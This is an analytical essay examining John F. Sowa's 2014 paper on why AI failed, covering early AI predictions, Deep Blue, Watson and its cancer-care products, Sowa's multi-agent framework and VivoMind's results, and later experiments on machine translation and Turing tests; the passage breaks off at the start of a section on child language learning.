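# John F. Sowa's "Why Has Artificial Intelligence Failed? And How Can It Succeed?" (2014)

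## What the essay argues, and its evidence from history

John F. Sowa, born in 1940, is an American computer scientist who spent thirty years in research and development at IBM and then co-founded the company VivoMind Research. His field is knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing facts and rules in a form a program can reason with. His best-known invention is the conceptual graph, a diagram notation for logic that later became part of an international standard. In 2014 he published *Why Has Artificial Intelligence Failed? And How Can It Succeed?* in the Mexican journal *Computación y Sistemas*. The essay is a five-page survey and reports no experiment. Sowa asks why the grand predictions of the 1960s failed and recommends a way of building systems that he thinks would do better. In Gelbukh's *Editorial* (2014), the issue's guest editor summarized the essay as saying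 that each method in AI is too narrow and that the way forward is to combine existing methods.

A small example shows what people in Sowa's field do all day. In *Architectures for Intelligent Systems* (2002) he drew the sentence "John is going to Boston by bus" as a conceptual graph. Boxes stand for concepts and circles for the relations between them. Typed out, with square brackets for the boxes and round ones for the circles, it looks like this (the three lines share a single "Go" box):

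```
[Go] → (Agent)       → [Person: John]
[Go] → (Destination) → [City: Boston]
[Go] → (Instrument)  → [Bus]
```

Each box means that something of that kind exists. In ordinary logic, the graph therefore means that there is a going, a person named John, a city named Boston and a bus, and that the going has John as its agent, Boston as its destination and the bus as its instrument. A program can follow the arrows to answer "How is John travelling?" If it also has an ontology (a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations among them) that lists buses as vehicles, it can conclude that John is in a vehicle. The notation also forces a writer to specify things that English leaves ambiguous. In the graph of "Tom believes Mary wants to marry a sailor", the sailor's box is inside Mary's wish, so there may be no such man. If the box were outside, the graph would mean that he exists.

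This is a symbolic method because it applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. A statistical method bases its answers on patterns in large amounts of data, and could learn that "bus" often follows "by" without anyone writing down what a bus is. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of the connections from data. Deep learning uses many layers of these units. Sowa spent his career on the symbolic side, which may influence where he places blame.

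### From failed predictions to a prescription

Sowa opens with three forecasts. According to a 1960 textbook on machine translation, the essential work was done. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that a machine surpassing people in every field would exist before 2000. Marvin Minsky, who advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is supposed to have said in 1968 that HAL, the film's talking computer, was a "conservative estimate" of the technology of the year 2001.

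Sowa thinks these claims were reasonable at the time, and he lists the results that made them so. Programs of the early 1960s answered questions in English, proved theorems in geometry and solved calculus problems. A Georgetown University system translated Russian physics papers, and its commercial descendant, SYSTRAN, was still in wide use in 2014. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than Samuel did. (Sowa adds that it beat the Connecticut state champion, which is not quite right. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, its opponent in 1962, R. W. Nealey, won that title only in 1966.)

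Sowa says the forecasters went wrong by allowing far too little time. Hardware improved exponentially, enough for a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but software theory and practice fell behind. Early progress was fast partly because the first AI programmers could draw on centuries of logic. Leibniz, for example, gave each basic concept a prime number and multiplied the primes to form compound concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as a rational animal, is 6. Since 6 is divisible by 2, one can establish by arithmetic alone that every human is an animal, and Leibniz built a calculator to do the division. By 1980, Sowa says, programmers had turned this earlier work in logic into software.

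Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982 raised hopes again. But by the end of the 1980s the software had failed to scale to larger applications, cheap microprocessors had displaced special-purpose machines, and funding had run out. People in the field call this an "AI winter". In the 1990s the Internet brought more text than careful logical analysis could handle, and researchers moved to what Sowa calls "shallow" statistical methods for search, data mining and translation.

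Sowa's central complaint is that AI is fragmented. The field has tools for nearly every aspect of intelligence, he writes, but specialists try to make their own tool do everything. Logicians join formal logics to formal ontologies and formal grammars, while neural-network researchers join networks into deeper networks. He faults both camps, including his own, and writes, "The true key to AI is the knowledge that there is no key." He calls for a framework in which any number of different methods can work together, in the spirit of Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that intelligence comes from many different processes that compete and negotiate. He proposes his own message-passing design, the Flexible Modular Framework, for this purpose.

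Sowa wants systems less clever than HAL but flexible and helpful, able to talk in the user's own language and to learn a new application by reading books and asking questions. He calls the technology of the past sixty years "sufficient" for that. His evidence is Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, whose builders needed no major breakthrough and worked largely with components they already had. He sees a shortage of people with the skill to put such systems together.

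### The predictions in the original

The sentence Sowa quotes from Émile Delavenay's *An Introduction to Machine Translation* (1960) is milder in context than it sounds in Sowa's essay. It begins by conceding that a great deal remains to be done, and on the previous page Delavenay admits that many problems are unsolved. The "essential" thing already accomplished was mostly a change of attitude. People had shed a taboo about handing language to machines, and the rest was "a matter of technique only". Delavenay was still too optimistic, though, since his first page calls the translating machine certain to become an accepted tool within a few years.

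His own postscript shows how far away that was. In June 1959 he gave a French foreword to a Georgetown researcher whose program had a vocabulary of about 4,000 words, chosen for chemistry and nuclear energy. An hour later he received a rough English translation. Great Britain had become "large Britain". The program routinely trimmed the endings off chemical names, and it turned the French word *future* into a new substance, "futide".

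Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the prediction as Sowa quotes it. A few lines later, Good adds that people would probably build the machine with the help of "a very large artificial neural net". He expected the net to learn what words mean through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so that its designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning first. He also wanted an ordinary computer for the more formal operations, and a large information-retrieval system. Delavenay hoped that the perceptron, an early neural network, would solve the remaining problems of syntax. Two of the three people whose predictions Sowa cites were therefore relying at least partly on learning machines, so their missed dates are evidence of general over-optimism in the 1960s rather than of a particular weakness in logic. Good's proposal also combines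 methods, though the neural network has the main role.

Minsky's remark is harder to trace because Sowa gives no reference for it. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled telling the director that computers would have good voices by 2001 but probably would not understand very well what they were saying. This is weak evidence of what he believed at the time, since the memory was more than forty years old and flattering to him. His optimism is documented elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes Minsky writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

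Other researchers shared the optimism of these three forecasters, but some opposed it. In the year of Delavenay's English edition, Bar-Hillel (1960) published a survey of machine translation with an appendix arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation, the standard Sowa applies in 2014, was not feasible. By 1972, bold forecasters were a minority. Muehlhauser also reports a survey from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, in which about 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

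### Can missed dates show why they were missed?

Sowa starts from predictions that missed their dates and ends with a plan, but the missed dates are not by themselves evidence that the plan would work. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguish timelines, which give a date, from plans, which hold that a certain course of action will reach a certain goal. A timeline fails when its date passes without the predicted result, while a plan fails only if somebody carries it out and the result does not appear.

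We may also learn little from predicted dates except about the people who give them. Armstrong and colleagues found that AI timelines varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and laymen. Good's predictions are a fair example. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he named 1978, in 1965 he said before the end of the century, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

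In his 2002 paper, Sowa listed three possible explanations for the same record: a digital computer cannot simulate human intelligence at all, nobody has yet found the right architecture, or human intelligence is too flexible for any fixed architecture. He chose to explore the last one. The 2014 essay no longer mentions the other two.

Sowa might also have considered Minsky (1992), who made nearly the same complaint two decades earlier in *Future of AI Technology*. Minsky wrote that programs that could play chess or read characters could not do each other's tasks, and that wherever he went people were quarrelling over logic and neural networks. He too wanted several representations in one system, and he gave a reason that Sowa's essay lacks. Statistics and neural networks may work well when many causes each have a small effect, while logic may do better when a few causes have large effects.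 But Minsky thought programs failed to cooperate because they lacked common sense. A child knows that you can pull with a string but not push with it, and no computer of the time did. If he was right, a better framework for passing messages would not have solved the problem, because the programs it connected would still have lacked common sense.

Halpin (2006) linked the AI winter to the failure of Sowa's own specialty, knowledge representation, on which the industry had largely rested. The claim appeared in a message to Sowa on a mailing list about the Semantic Web (a project to give web pages machine-readable meaning). Sowa admits in his essay that the software of the late 1980s failed to scale, but he does not consider whether hand-written knowledge was the part that failed.

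The field's fragmentation may even be a result of its failure to build general systems, rather than the cause. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert programs in the 1970s partly because general systems were very hard to build. This explanation seems at least as plausible as Sowa's, and Sowa's essay gives no evidence against it.

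Sowa's chronology is also too simple. He describes one winter, at the end of the 1980s, and connects it with the fading of the early predictions. Yet Muehlhauser found that few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercially useful expert systems. Digital Equipment's R1, which configured computer orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The essay also omits an earlier setback. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work. This seems to conflict with Sowa's remark that the translation technology of the 1960s gave useful results, although a physicist may well accept output that a committee would reject. Work on logic also continued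 after statistics took over. Pitkäranta (2025) objects to calling the early 2000s a winter because the Semantic Web, built on logic and ontologies, gained momentum from 2001.

### Sufficient technology and lagging theory

Sowa holds that software theory failed to keep up with hardware, and also that existing technology is enough. Both claims can be true if the components were good and the missing theory was about how to join them. That was his position in 2002, when he said that AI had an impressive collection of components but no comparably successful architecture. In that case, however, existing technology is enough only for the components, and a way to join them could be the major breakthrough he says nobody needs. He partly concedes this when he writes that Minsky's society of mind needs much more detail about how its processes should interact.

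Sowa's history makes the difficulty worse. If early AI moved fast because it could draw on existing logic, and that logic had been implemented in software by 1980, we would expect further progress to need new theory. Watson was impressive, but it did not learn new subjects by reading books and asking questions, which is what Sowa wants successful systems to do.

The historical argument therefore leaves the diagnosis open, and the essay has to rest on what it claims about machines. Some of those claims describe 2014, and no later system can make them false in retrospect. Later systems can still show whether the limits lay where Sowa put them. These are the claims open to test:

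- Professional human translation is far superior to fully automatic translation. Blind comparisons by competent judges can test this.
- Pattern matching lets a computer pass for human in a short conversation but not in complex interactions. Sowa reports this as the consensus and calls the Turing test irrelevant to success, so longer and harder conversations are the fair trial.
- No AI system learns, understands and uses language as quickly and accurately as a three-year-old. Speed of learning and quality of use are separate matters here, and a machine could match the child in one without the other.
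- A successful system should be able to learn a specialised application from books and questions. The trial is to give a machine unfamiliar material and see what it can then do.
- The technology of 2014 was sufficient for such systems. If the systems that finally managed it depended on later inventions, this claim loses most of its support.
- Success requires a framework that can support any combination of methods. A single learned method that did the work of many would count heavily against it, and so would a combined system that did no better than its best part.

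## The systems he offered as evidence: Deep Blue, Watson and a society of agents

Sowa cites two IBM machines as evidence and proposes a design of his own as a remedy. He thinks Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, showed the value of fast hardware but did little for AI research. Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Sowa says it matched human performance by combining language analysis, reasoning, machine learning and large volumes of data.

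Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead, using 480 purpose-built chess chips to examine between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, and the team also supplied a book of openings and a database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue won the six-game match by 3½ to 2½. Sowa's verdict seems fair, because although Deep Blue did combine several sources of skill, all of them served chess and the chips could do nothing else.

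He had praised a much weaker chess program in his 2002 paper because it learned. Robert Levinson's Morph started with only the legal moves and played against Gnu Chess, a master-level program that could not learn. After each game, Morph worked backwards from the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) to estimate a value for every position, and stored the positions as graphs. It then chose moves that led to positions resembling those with high values. Sowa writes that Morph could play decently after a few thousand games, but he gives no rating.

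### How Watson chose an answer

Ferrucci and colleagues, who built Watson, explained its design in *Building Watson* (2010). One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Richard Nixon.

Watson first parsed the clue to determine that the answer was a man whom somebody had pardoned. It then searched its stored text and databases for candidate answers without choosing one. The team aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Later steps could not recover a right answer that was missing from the list.

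Next, Watson looked for evidence about each promising candidate, such as the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than fifty programs scored such evidence using different methods. One that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, since both names are in the passage. So did one that compared word order. A third compared grammatical and logical structure, and it gave Nixon a higher score because he receives the pardon in both the clue and the passage.

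Watson still had to decide how far to trust each scorer. It learned this from old clues with known answers, using a standard statistical method called logistic regression:

```
confidence = 1 / (1 + e^-(b + w1*x1 + w2*x2 + w3*x3 + ...))
```

Each x is one scorer's mark for a candidate, each w is the learned weight of that scorer, and b is a learned constant. In an invented example, the three scorers have weights 1, 1 and 3, and b is −3. Nixon's marks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the sum is 1.4 and the confidence is about 80%. Ford's are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is −0.7 and the confidence is about 33%. Watson ranked its candidates this way and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best one was high enough for the state of the game.

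The weights let Watson work with bad evidence, but they also allowed mistakes that a strict rule would have prevented. In the televised match, Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". The category counted as evidence against a Canadian city but did not rule one out. Watson's confidence in the answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

Watson won the match easily, with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Part of its lead came from its very steady timing on the buzzer, which it pressed with a mechanical thumb. The builders' own tests are better evidence of how well it could answer questions. An older IBM question-answering system, which the team adapted in about a month, got roughly 13% right when it had to answer every clue, while Watson eventually reached about 70%.

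Murdock and colleagues (2012), in *Typing candidate answers using type coercion*, switched off all the programs that checked whether a candidate answer was the right kind of thing, such as a country when the clue asked for one. Together, these programs had added nearly 5% to Watson's accuracy. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. They concluded that the way they combined the techniques mattered far more than any one of them. These findings support Sowa better than his own essay does, since it cites no measurements.

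But Watson is evidence for a particular kind of combination, in which a statistical model trained on thousands of solved examples set the weight given to each method. The methods did not negotiate with one another.

Sowa is right that many of Watson's parts were old. He points out that its English parser was over 20 years old, and that a special pattern matcher built for the project was slower and less general than Prolog, a logic-programming language over 30 years old. But he undersells the engineering when he complains that procedural code "lashed together" the modules. Watson's components ran inside a general framework, UIMA, in which each program reads a shared record of the text and adds its own notes to it. IBM had developed UIMA before the *Jeopardy!* project, and it already did part of what Sowa wanted a new framework to do.

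In a later talk, *Knowledge Graphs*, Sowa (2019) compared Watson with Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge in logic. After 25 years, $100 million and 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc had 600,000 concepts and five million axioms, but it still could not learn from a textbook. Sowa argues that Cyc fell short because it relied on a single paradigm, formal logic, while Watson used many. He concedes that Cyc was not designed for game shows and that IBM put a large team on one problem. These differences alone could account for the result, so the comparison is weak evidence that many methods work better than one. In the same talk he asked whether anyone could build a Watson without three dozen PhD researchers, a number that gives a fair idea of how much work separated "readily available" components from a finished system.

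### Watson in the cancer clinic

The essay says that a version of Watson was being used to diagnose cancer and other diseases, and that it gave physicians better advice than search engines did. Sowa cites a Reuters report from February 2013, but its headline is about choosing cancer treatment rather than diagnosing cancer. Choosing treatment was the main use IBM was developing with large cancer hospitals.

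The best-known of these projects, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, went badly. The centre began work on a Watson-based adviser in 2012, starting with leukaemia. Auditors of the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that the centre had spent about $62 million on it. Doctors had not used it to treat patients outside the pilot tests, and it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. But the auditors were examining contracts and payments, and said their findings were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or how well it worked.

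In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by a second product, Watson for Oncology. In one case, a hypothetical lung-cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which trained the system, said this advice came up in testing. According to the documents, much of the problem was that doctors had trained the system on small numbers of invented cases, which reflected their own preferences, instead of large numbers of real patient records.

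Some results were better. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, found that the system agreed with a panel of specialists at an Indian hospital in 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases. Agreement with specialists does not show that patients do better or that the specialists needed the advice. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

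Sowa's medical example therefore failed as a product, but that is weak evidence against combining methods. Poor integration with hospital records would have made a neural network fail too, and IBM gave the Watson name to products quite different from the quiz machine. The training problem is more relevant. *Jeopardy!* had supplied thousands of old clues, each with one agreed answer, from which Watson could learn how much weight to give each of its scorers. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of agreed answers, because doctors disagree and the outcome of the treatment not given is unknown. A combined system needs some way to resolve conflicting results from its parts, and the method Watson used for *Jeopardy!* did not carry over to cancer treatment.

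Sowa still favored this approach in a 2019 talk, where he again presented Watson Paths, a medical version of Watson, as a "hybrid with multiple paradigms". The system turns a description of a patient's symptoms into a graph of assertions, then extends the graph step by step until it meets a criterion for the task. Sowa gave no clinical results for it.

### From Minsky's society to a message board

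The essay's remedy starts from Minsky's society of mind. *Examining the Society of Mind* traces the theory to discussions between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. In Minsky's 1986 book, an agent is a process too simple to be intelligent on its own. A child stacking blocks has an agent called Builder, which only switches on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Another agent, Wrecker, acts to knock the tower over. If the two conflict for long, the agent above them, which drives the child to play with blocks, weakens, and a rival such as hunger takes over.

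Turning this into software took a long time. Eighteen years after the book, *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described an architecture of many agents for everyday reasoning that was still in development.

Sowa's agents are much bigger than Minsky's. An agent in his Flexible Modular Framework (FMF) can be a whole database, a theorem prover, a parser or a person at a keyboard. The agents need to know nothing about each other's insides. They communicate through a blackboard, a shared message board of the kind used in Linda, a system for coordinating parallel programs. A message has six parts:

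- the language of the message, such as English or a notation for logic
- the source, meaning the sender
- an identifier for the message
- the destination, which the sender may leave blank
- the speech act, which states whether the message is a question, a command, an assertion, a promise and so on
- the content

Leaving a message's destination blank gives the design much of its flexibility. In a mailing-list post, Sowa (2006) gave the example of a program that has no information about which printers exist. It can post the question "Can anybody print this message?", and any module that recognises the pattern can take the job. New modules can join by announcing which messages they accept. Messages also specify a speech act because the same content, such as "The door is closed", may be a report, a question or an order, and a program needs this information to interpret it correctly.

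The following hypothetical exchange uses a library database rule from Sowa's 2002 paper: if a borrower has checked out a copy of a book and a staff member returns it, the copy is available. KIF is a notation for logic, and SQL is the usual language for querying databases.

| Language | Source | Id | Destination | Speech act | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | reader | 1 | (blank) | question | Is a copy of *Emma* available? |
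| KIF | translator | 2 | (blank) | question | (exists ((?c Copy)) (and (CopyOf ?c Emma) (Available ?c))) |
| SQL | rule program | 3 | catalogue | question | SELECT copy FROM loans WHERE title = 'Emma' AND returned = 'yes' |
| KIF | catalogue | 4 | rule program | assertion | (and (CheckedOut copy17) (Returned copy17)) |
| KIF | rule program | 5 | translator | assertion | (Available copy17) |
| English | translator | 6 | reader | assertion | Yes, copy 17 is available. |

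The reader sends a question without addressing it to a particular program, and the translator picks it up because that program handles English. The translator posts a version in logic, which the rule program recognises. The rule program has a definition of "available" but no records, so it queries the catalogue. A small wrapper around the catalogue converts the result into logic, the rule program draws the conclusion, and the translator puts it into English.

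Suppose someone borrowed copy 17 again this morning. If the catalogue keeps old loans, the facts in message 4 are still true of the earlier loan, and because the rule doesn't refer to time, the reader gets a wrong answer. Nothing was wrong with any of the messages, but the programs lacked knowledge that, as Minsky's 1992 complaint implies, a framework cannot supply.

The format also has no part for the sender's confidence, which Watson depended on. A module could put a number in the content, but then somebody would have to decide whether one module's 80% should count as much as another's. Majumdar and Sowa (2009), in *Two Paradigms Are Better Than One, and Multiple Paradigms Are Even Better*, recognised the problem and listed what a society of agents must do: share out tasks, judge results, encourage agents that do well, restrain those that mislead, and combine many answers into one coherent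 answer. They thought the hardest part was making independent agents behave like a single mind with consistent goals.

Arun Majumdar, who co-founded VivoMind with Sowa, organised the agents like a company. A "chief executive" agent deals with the outside world and gives the system a consistent personality. Below it are vice presidents for the major divisions, then directors, managers and specialists that do particular tasks. The hierarchy determines who may give orders and lets a manager compare the work of several specialists, but it doesn't establish how the manager knows which specialist is right. Watson had a method for doing this, at least for quiz questions.

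By 2006, Sowa wrote, his group had built parts of the FMF, including wrappers that let any module query some relational databases and modules that translated between several logic notations. He planned to release the platform as open source and sell modules for it, like "Lego blocks for computer systems".

### VivoMind's own results

Most of VivoMind's applications relied on a program that found analogies between conceptual graphs. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sowa and Majumdar (2003) used it to compare a cat with a car. Using WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of word meanings, the program paired the heart with the engine, paws with wheels, and the stomach with the fuel tank. It looked for similar labels and similar arrangements of parts. For instance, food passes from mouth to stomach to bowel much as fuel passes from the fuel cap to the tank to the combustion chamber.

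The program could also recognise the same information in two unlike forms, an ability the FMF badly needs. Sowa and Majumdar gave it two descriptions of some coloured blocks and pyramids, one from a database and one from an English sentence. The graphs of these descriptions had different numbers of boxes and circles and shared no type labels. The program found two transformations that turned one graph into the other. Each worked several times in exactly the same way, so a coincidence was unlikely. However, the example was small, and Sowa had already worked out the mapping by hand in a book published in 2000.

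Their main claim against a rival program, the Structure Mapping Engine, was speed. The rival's running time grows with N³, where N is the number of nodes, while VivoMind's basic methods take time proportional to N log N. From these growth rates, rather than by timing the programs, they calculated that for WordNet's 100,000 or so nodes, what took their program one second would take the other 30 years. They mention that a later version of the rival first used a search engine to reduce the number of candidates. Their own program's most flexible method, the one that matched the blocks, was much slower than N log N, and they used it only on small pieces.

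The largest job was for a corporation with programs up to forty years old. VivoMind had to compare 1.5 million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, with 100 megabytes of English documentation and find where they disagreed. The team first translated the COBOL into conceptual graphs. Because the graphs were precise, the software could use them to resolve ambiguities in the English. Majumdar and a colleague, André LeClerc, checked the weaker matches by hand.

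Some of the discoveries are convincing because anyone could verify them. The software found that two computers were listed as employees. A programmer had entered them as staff named Bob and Sally in 1979 because he needed a way to bill clients for machine time, and the company issued them pay cheques for more than twenty years. The software also found that the documentation and the programs used different locations to determine a client's market, so managers had been relying on a false assumption for years.

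According to Sowa, the job took 15 person-weeks, whereas a major consulting firm had estimated 40 people for two years. That would be a saving of more than 250 to 1, but nobody tested the firm's estimate by doing the work its way, and a firm that sells labour has an incentive to estimate high. Neither account includes the number of discrepancies the software missed.

VivoMind's only reported contest against other systems was in information extraction. The task was to read research reports and fill in a table with data from them. Sowa says his group's system got 96% of the entries right, the runner-up among twelve systems got 73%, and most got less than half. The margin is impressive if the conditions were equal. Sowa does not name the organiser or the competitors, or give the number of entries, and his group had added a chemistry ontology for the task. (He credits the system to Kyndi, a company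 he joined after VivoMind, according to his web page, *John F. Sowa*. His 2019 slides also present the COBOL job as an application of Kyndi technology, though VivoMind had done it by 2003.)

Even a fair win in that contest would be uncertain evidence for a society of different methods. The system translated every sentence into conceptual graphs, stored the graphs and searched them. In 2003 Sowa and Majumdar wrote that their language interpreter used analogies "at every step", and that logic itself was a disciplined form of analogy. They may have been right, but this approach somewhat resembles that of the specialist whom Sowa criticises in 2014 for making a favourite tool do everything. To show that the variety of methods mattered, they would have had to remove some methods and measure the loss in performance, as Watson's builders did.

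The oil and gas project came closest to Sowa's hope for a machine that learns a subject from books. It used 79 documents, made up of reports on oil and gas fields and chapters of a geology textbook. It also relied on an ontology of the subject that geologists from the University of Utah had written in simplified English. A geologist wrote a paragraph describing a possible field, and the system searched for the most similar known one. Several terms in the query, such as "lowstand fan" and "passive margin", were missing from the ontology. The system made provisional graphs for them, found matching patterns in two textbook chapters, and used these to connect the query with a report on a field called Vautreuil. This is a promising demonstration of reading for a purpose, but Sowa shows only this one query in detail and gives no overall score, so it is unclear how often the method found the right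 field.

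## Experiments on what he said machines could not do

Sowa's claims about what machines could not do are easier to judge than his history of the field, because researchers have run experiments on all of them. The claims concern translation, conversation, a small child's command of language, and learning from books.

### Is professional translation still far superior?

Sowa wrote that "professional human translation is still far superior" to machine translation by the standard of fully automatic high-quality translation. The best regular test of this claim is the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where raters score human and machine translations of the same new texts.

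*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers deliberately picked difficult news articles, social media posts and speech, and added some fiction. For most languages, professional annotators read passages of about 100 words in the context of the whole document. They marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Fifteen language pairs had a human translation, which was in the top group for only six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translator.

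| Translation | Best machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Different people rated different languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Machines learn from text, but the amount of text in a language does not fully explain where humans beat them. Humans won in Icelandic and Estonian, which have little text, but also in Japanese, which has plenty, and a machine won in Bhojpuri, which has little. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the machines often wrote Swahili instead, and even the human translation scored below 10. The Maasai raters also agreed with each other only weakly,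 so that result is weak evidence of who translates better.

The human translators were professionals, but their work was not edited as a published book or a sworn translation would be. For Czech to German, a single annotator did all the rating. Raters may also work too fast to notice subtle faults. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 professional translators 497 English passages from the 2024 contest, with eight Russian versions of each. One version was by a human and seven were by leading machines. The contest's own raters had spent a median of 34 seconds on each version. The 13 translators took more than six minutes and found about seven times as many errors. They scored the human version and the best machine almost exactly equal, at 83.9 out of 100. Popov and colleagues concluded that the machines may have overtaken the human in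 accuracy but still wrote less fluent Russian.

The 2026 contest looks better for humans. WMT planned for raters to compare translations of the same passage side by side, and many of the texts were transcripts of videos, which raters judged against the video. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) recomputed the results from the published ratings and found that people translating from scratch came first among 44 entries. However, only six of the 16 language pairs they examined had human translations, and three of those six were Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where humans had already won in 2025.

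The human translators' lead also seems to have been small. Kanojia and colleagues had entered a selection of machine translations of their own. This selection scored 5.7 points below the human translators on the passages they shared, and 5.9 points below the average of six strong machine systems on the passages it shared with those systems. The two sets of passages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best machines and the humans scored nearly the same.

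Automatic judges cannot settle the matter. The AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the same from-scratch human translations about 13th on average, and ranked human-corrected machine translations highest.

Machines also still make mistakes that a competent translator would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples from contributors around the world. Each contributor supplied a text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. The organisers accepted a text only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke a rule. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses, although the nurses must be men to hold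 that record.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule on only about 42% of the texts in the evaluation set. Contributors chose these texts to defeat machines, so the figure does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Even on these texts, bilingual annotators who had not yet seen the rules scored the human translations only modestly higher than Gemini's, at 81 points on average against 77. After they had seen the rules, the scores were 91 and 68.

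Literary translation is harder to score. Machines received some of their highest scores in the 2025 contest on fiction, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that annotators who look for errors may reward a translation that is correct but lifeless. The English fiction was also an amateur story from a fan site. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a better test, in which fifteen readers compared published English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by an elaborate LLM system. They could not reliably tell which was which, yet in close reading they preferred the human version by a statistically significant margin. Readers tended to favour whichever version they believed to be human, but since their guesses were unreliable, this bias is unlikely to explain the whole preference. The experiment had only two readers per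 book and did not test whether the machine could sustain a voice over 300 pages.

Humans are therefore no longer "far superior" with ordinary prose in most of the major languages tested. They still have a clear lead in Icelandic and probably a smaller one in good fiction.

### Short conversations and complex ones

Sowa reported a consensus that computers could imitate people "in a short conversation, but not in complex interactions". He called the Turing test irrelevant to success, so a pass would not refute his main argument, but it would be relevant to where he thought the limit lay.

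The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known recent Turing tests. In an early version, described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was a person or a machine. Their result for GPT-4 is the title of another paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). The one-partner version is fairly easy for the machine because the judge has no real person to compare it with.

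In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen used the three-party test that Turing had proposed, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must pick the person. Judges would pick a perfect imitation about half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more often than the real people when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of character, but it did much worse without those instructions. The researchers also tested ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from the 1960s, and judges usually recognized it as the machine even in a short conversation.

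These conversations were short, so they test only what Sowa had already conceded machines could do. Experiments on persuasion come closer to testing what he said they could not do. To change people's minds, a system must find out why they hold a view and respond to unscripted objections. At the end of 2024, Jones and Bergen's review found no evidence that LLMs were much more persuasive than human experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

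This is strong evidence that machines can handle a demanding exchange with a stranger, but not that they can pass for human. A system might persuade people by recalling more facts than any canvasser could, and thereby reveal that it is a machine. A fair test of Sowa's exact words would be an hours-long conversation with a judge trying to expose the machine. But his practical complaint was that automated telephone systems became useless when a caller strayed from the script, and an LLM that can argue with a debate champion does not have that problem.

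### The three-year-old

Sowa wrote that no AI system could learn, understand and use language as "quickly and accurately" as a three-year-old. One half of this claim has held up much better than the other.

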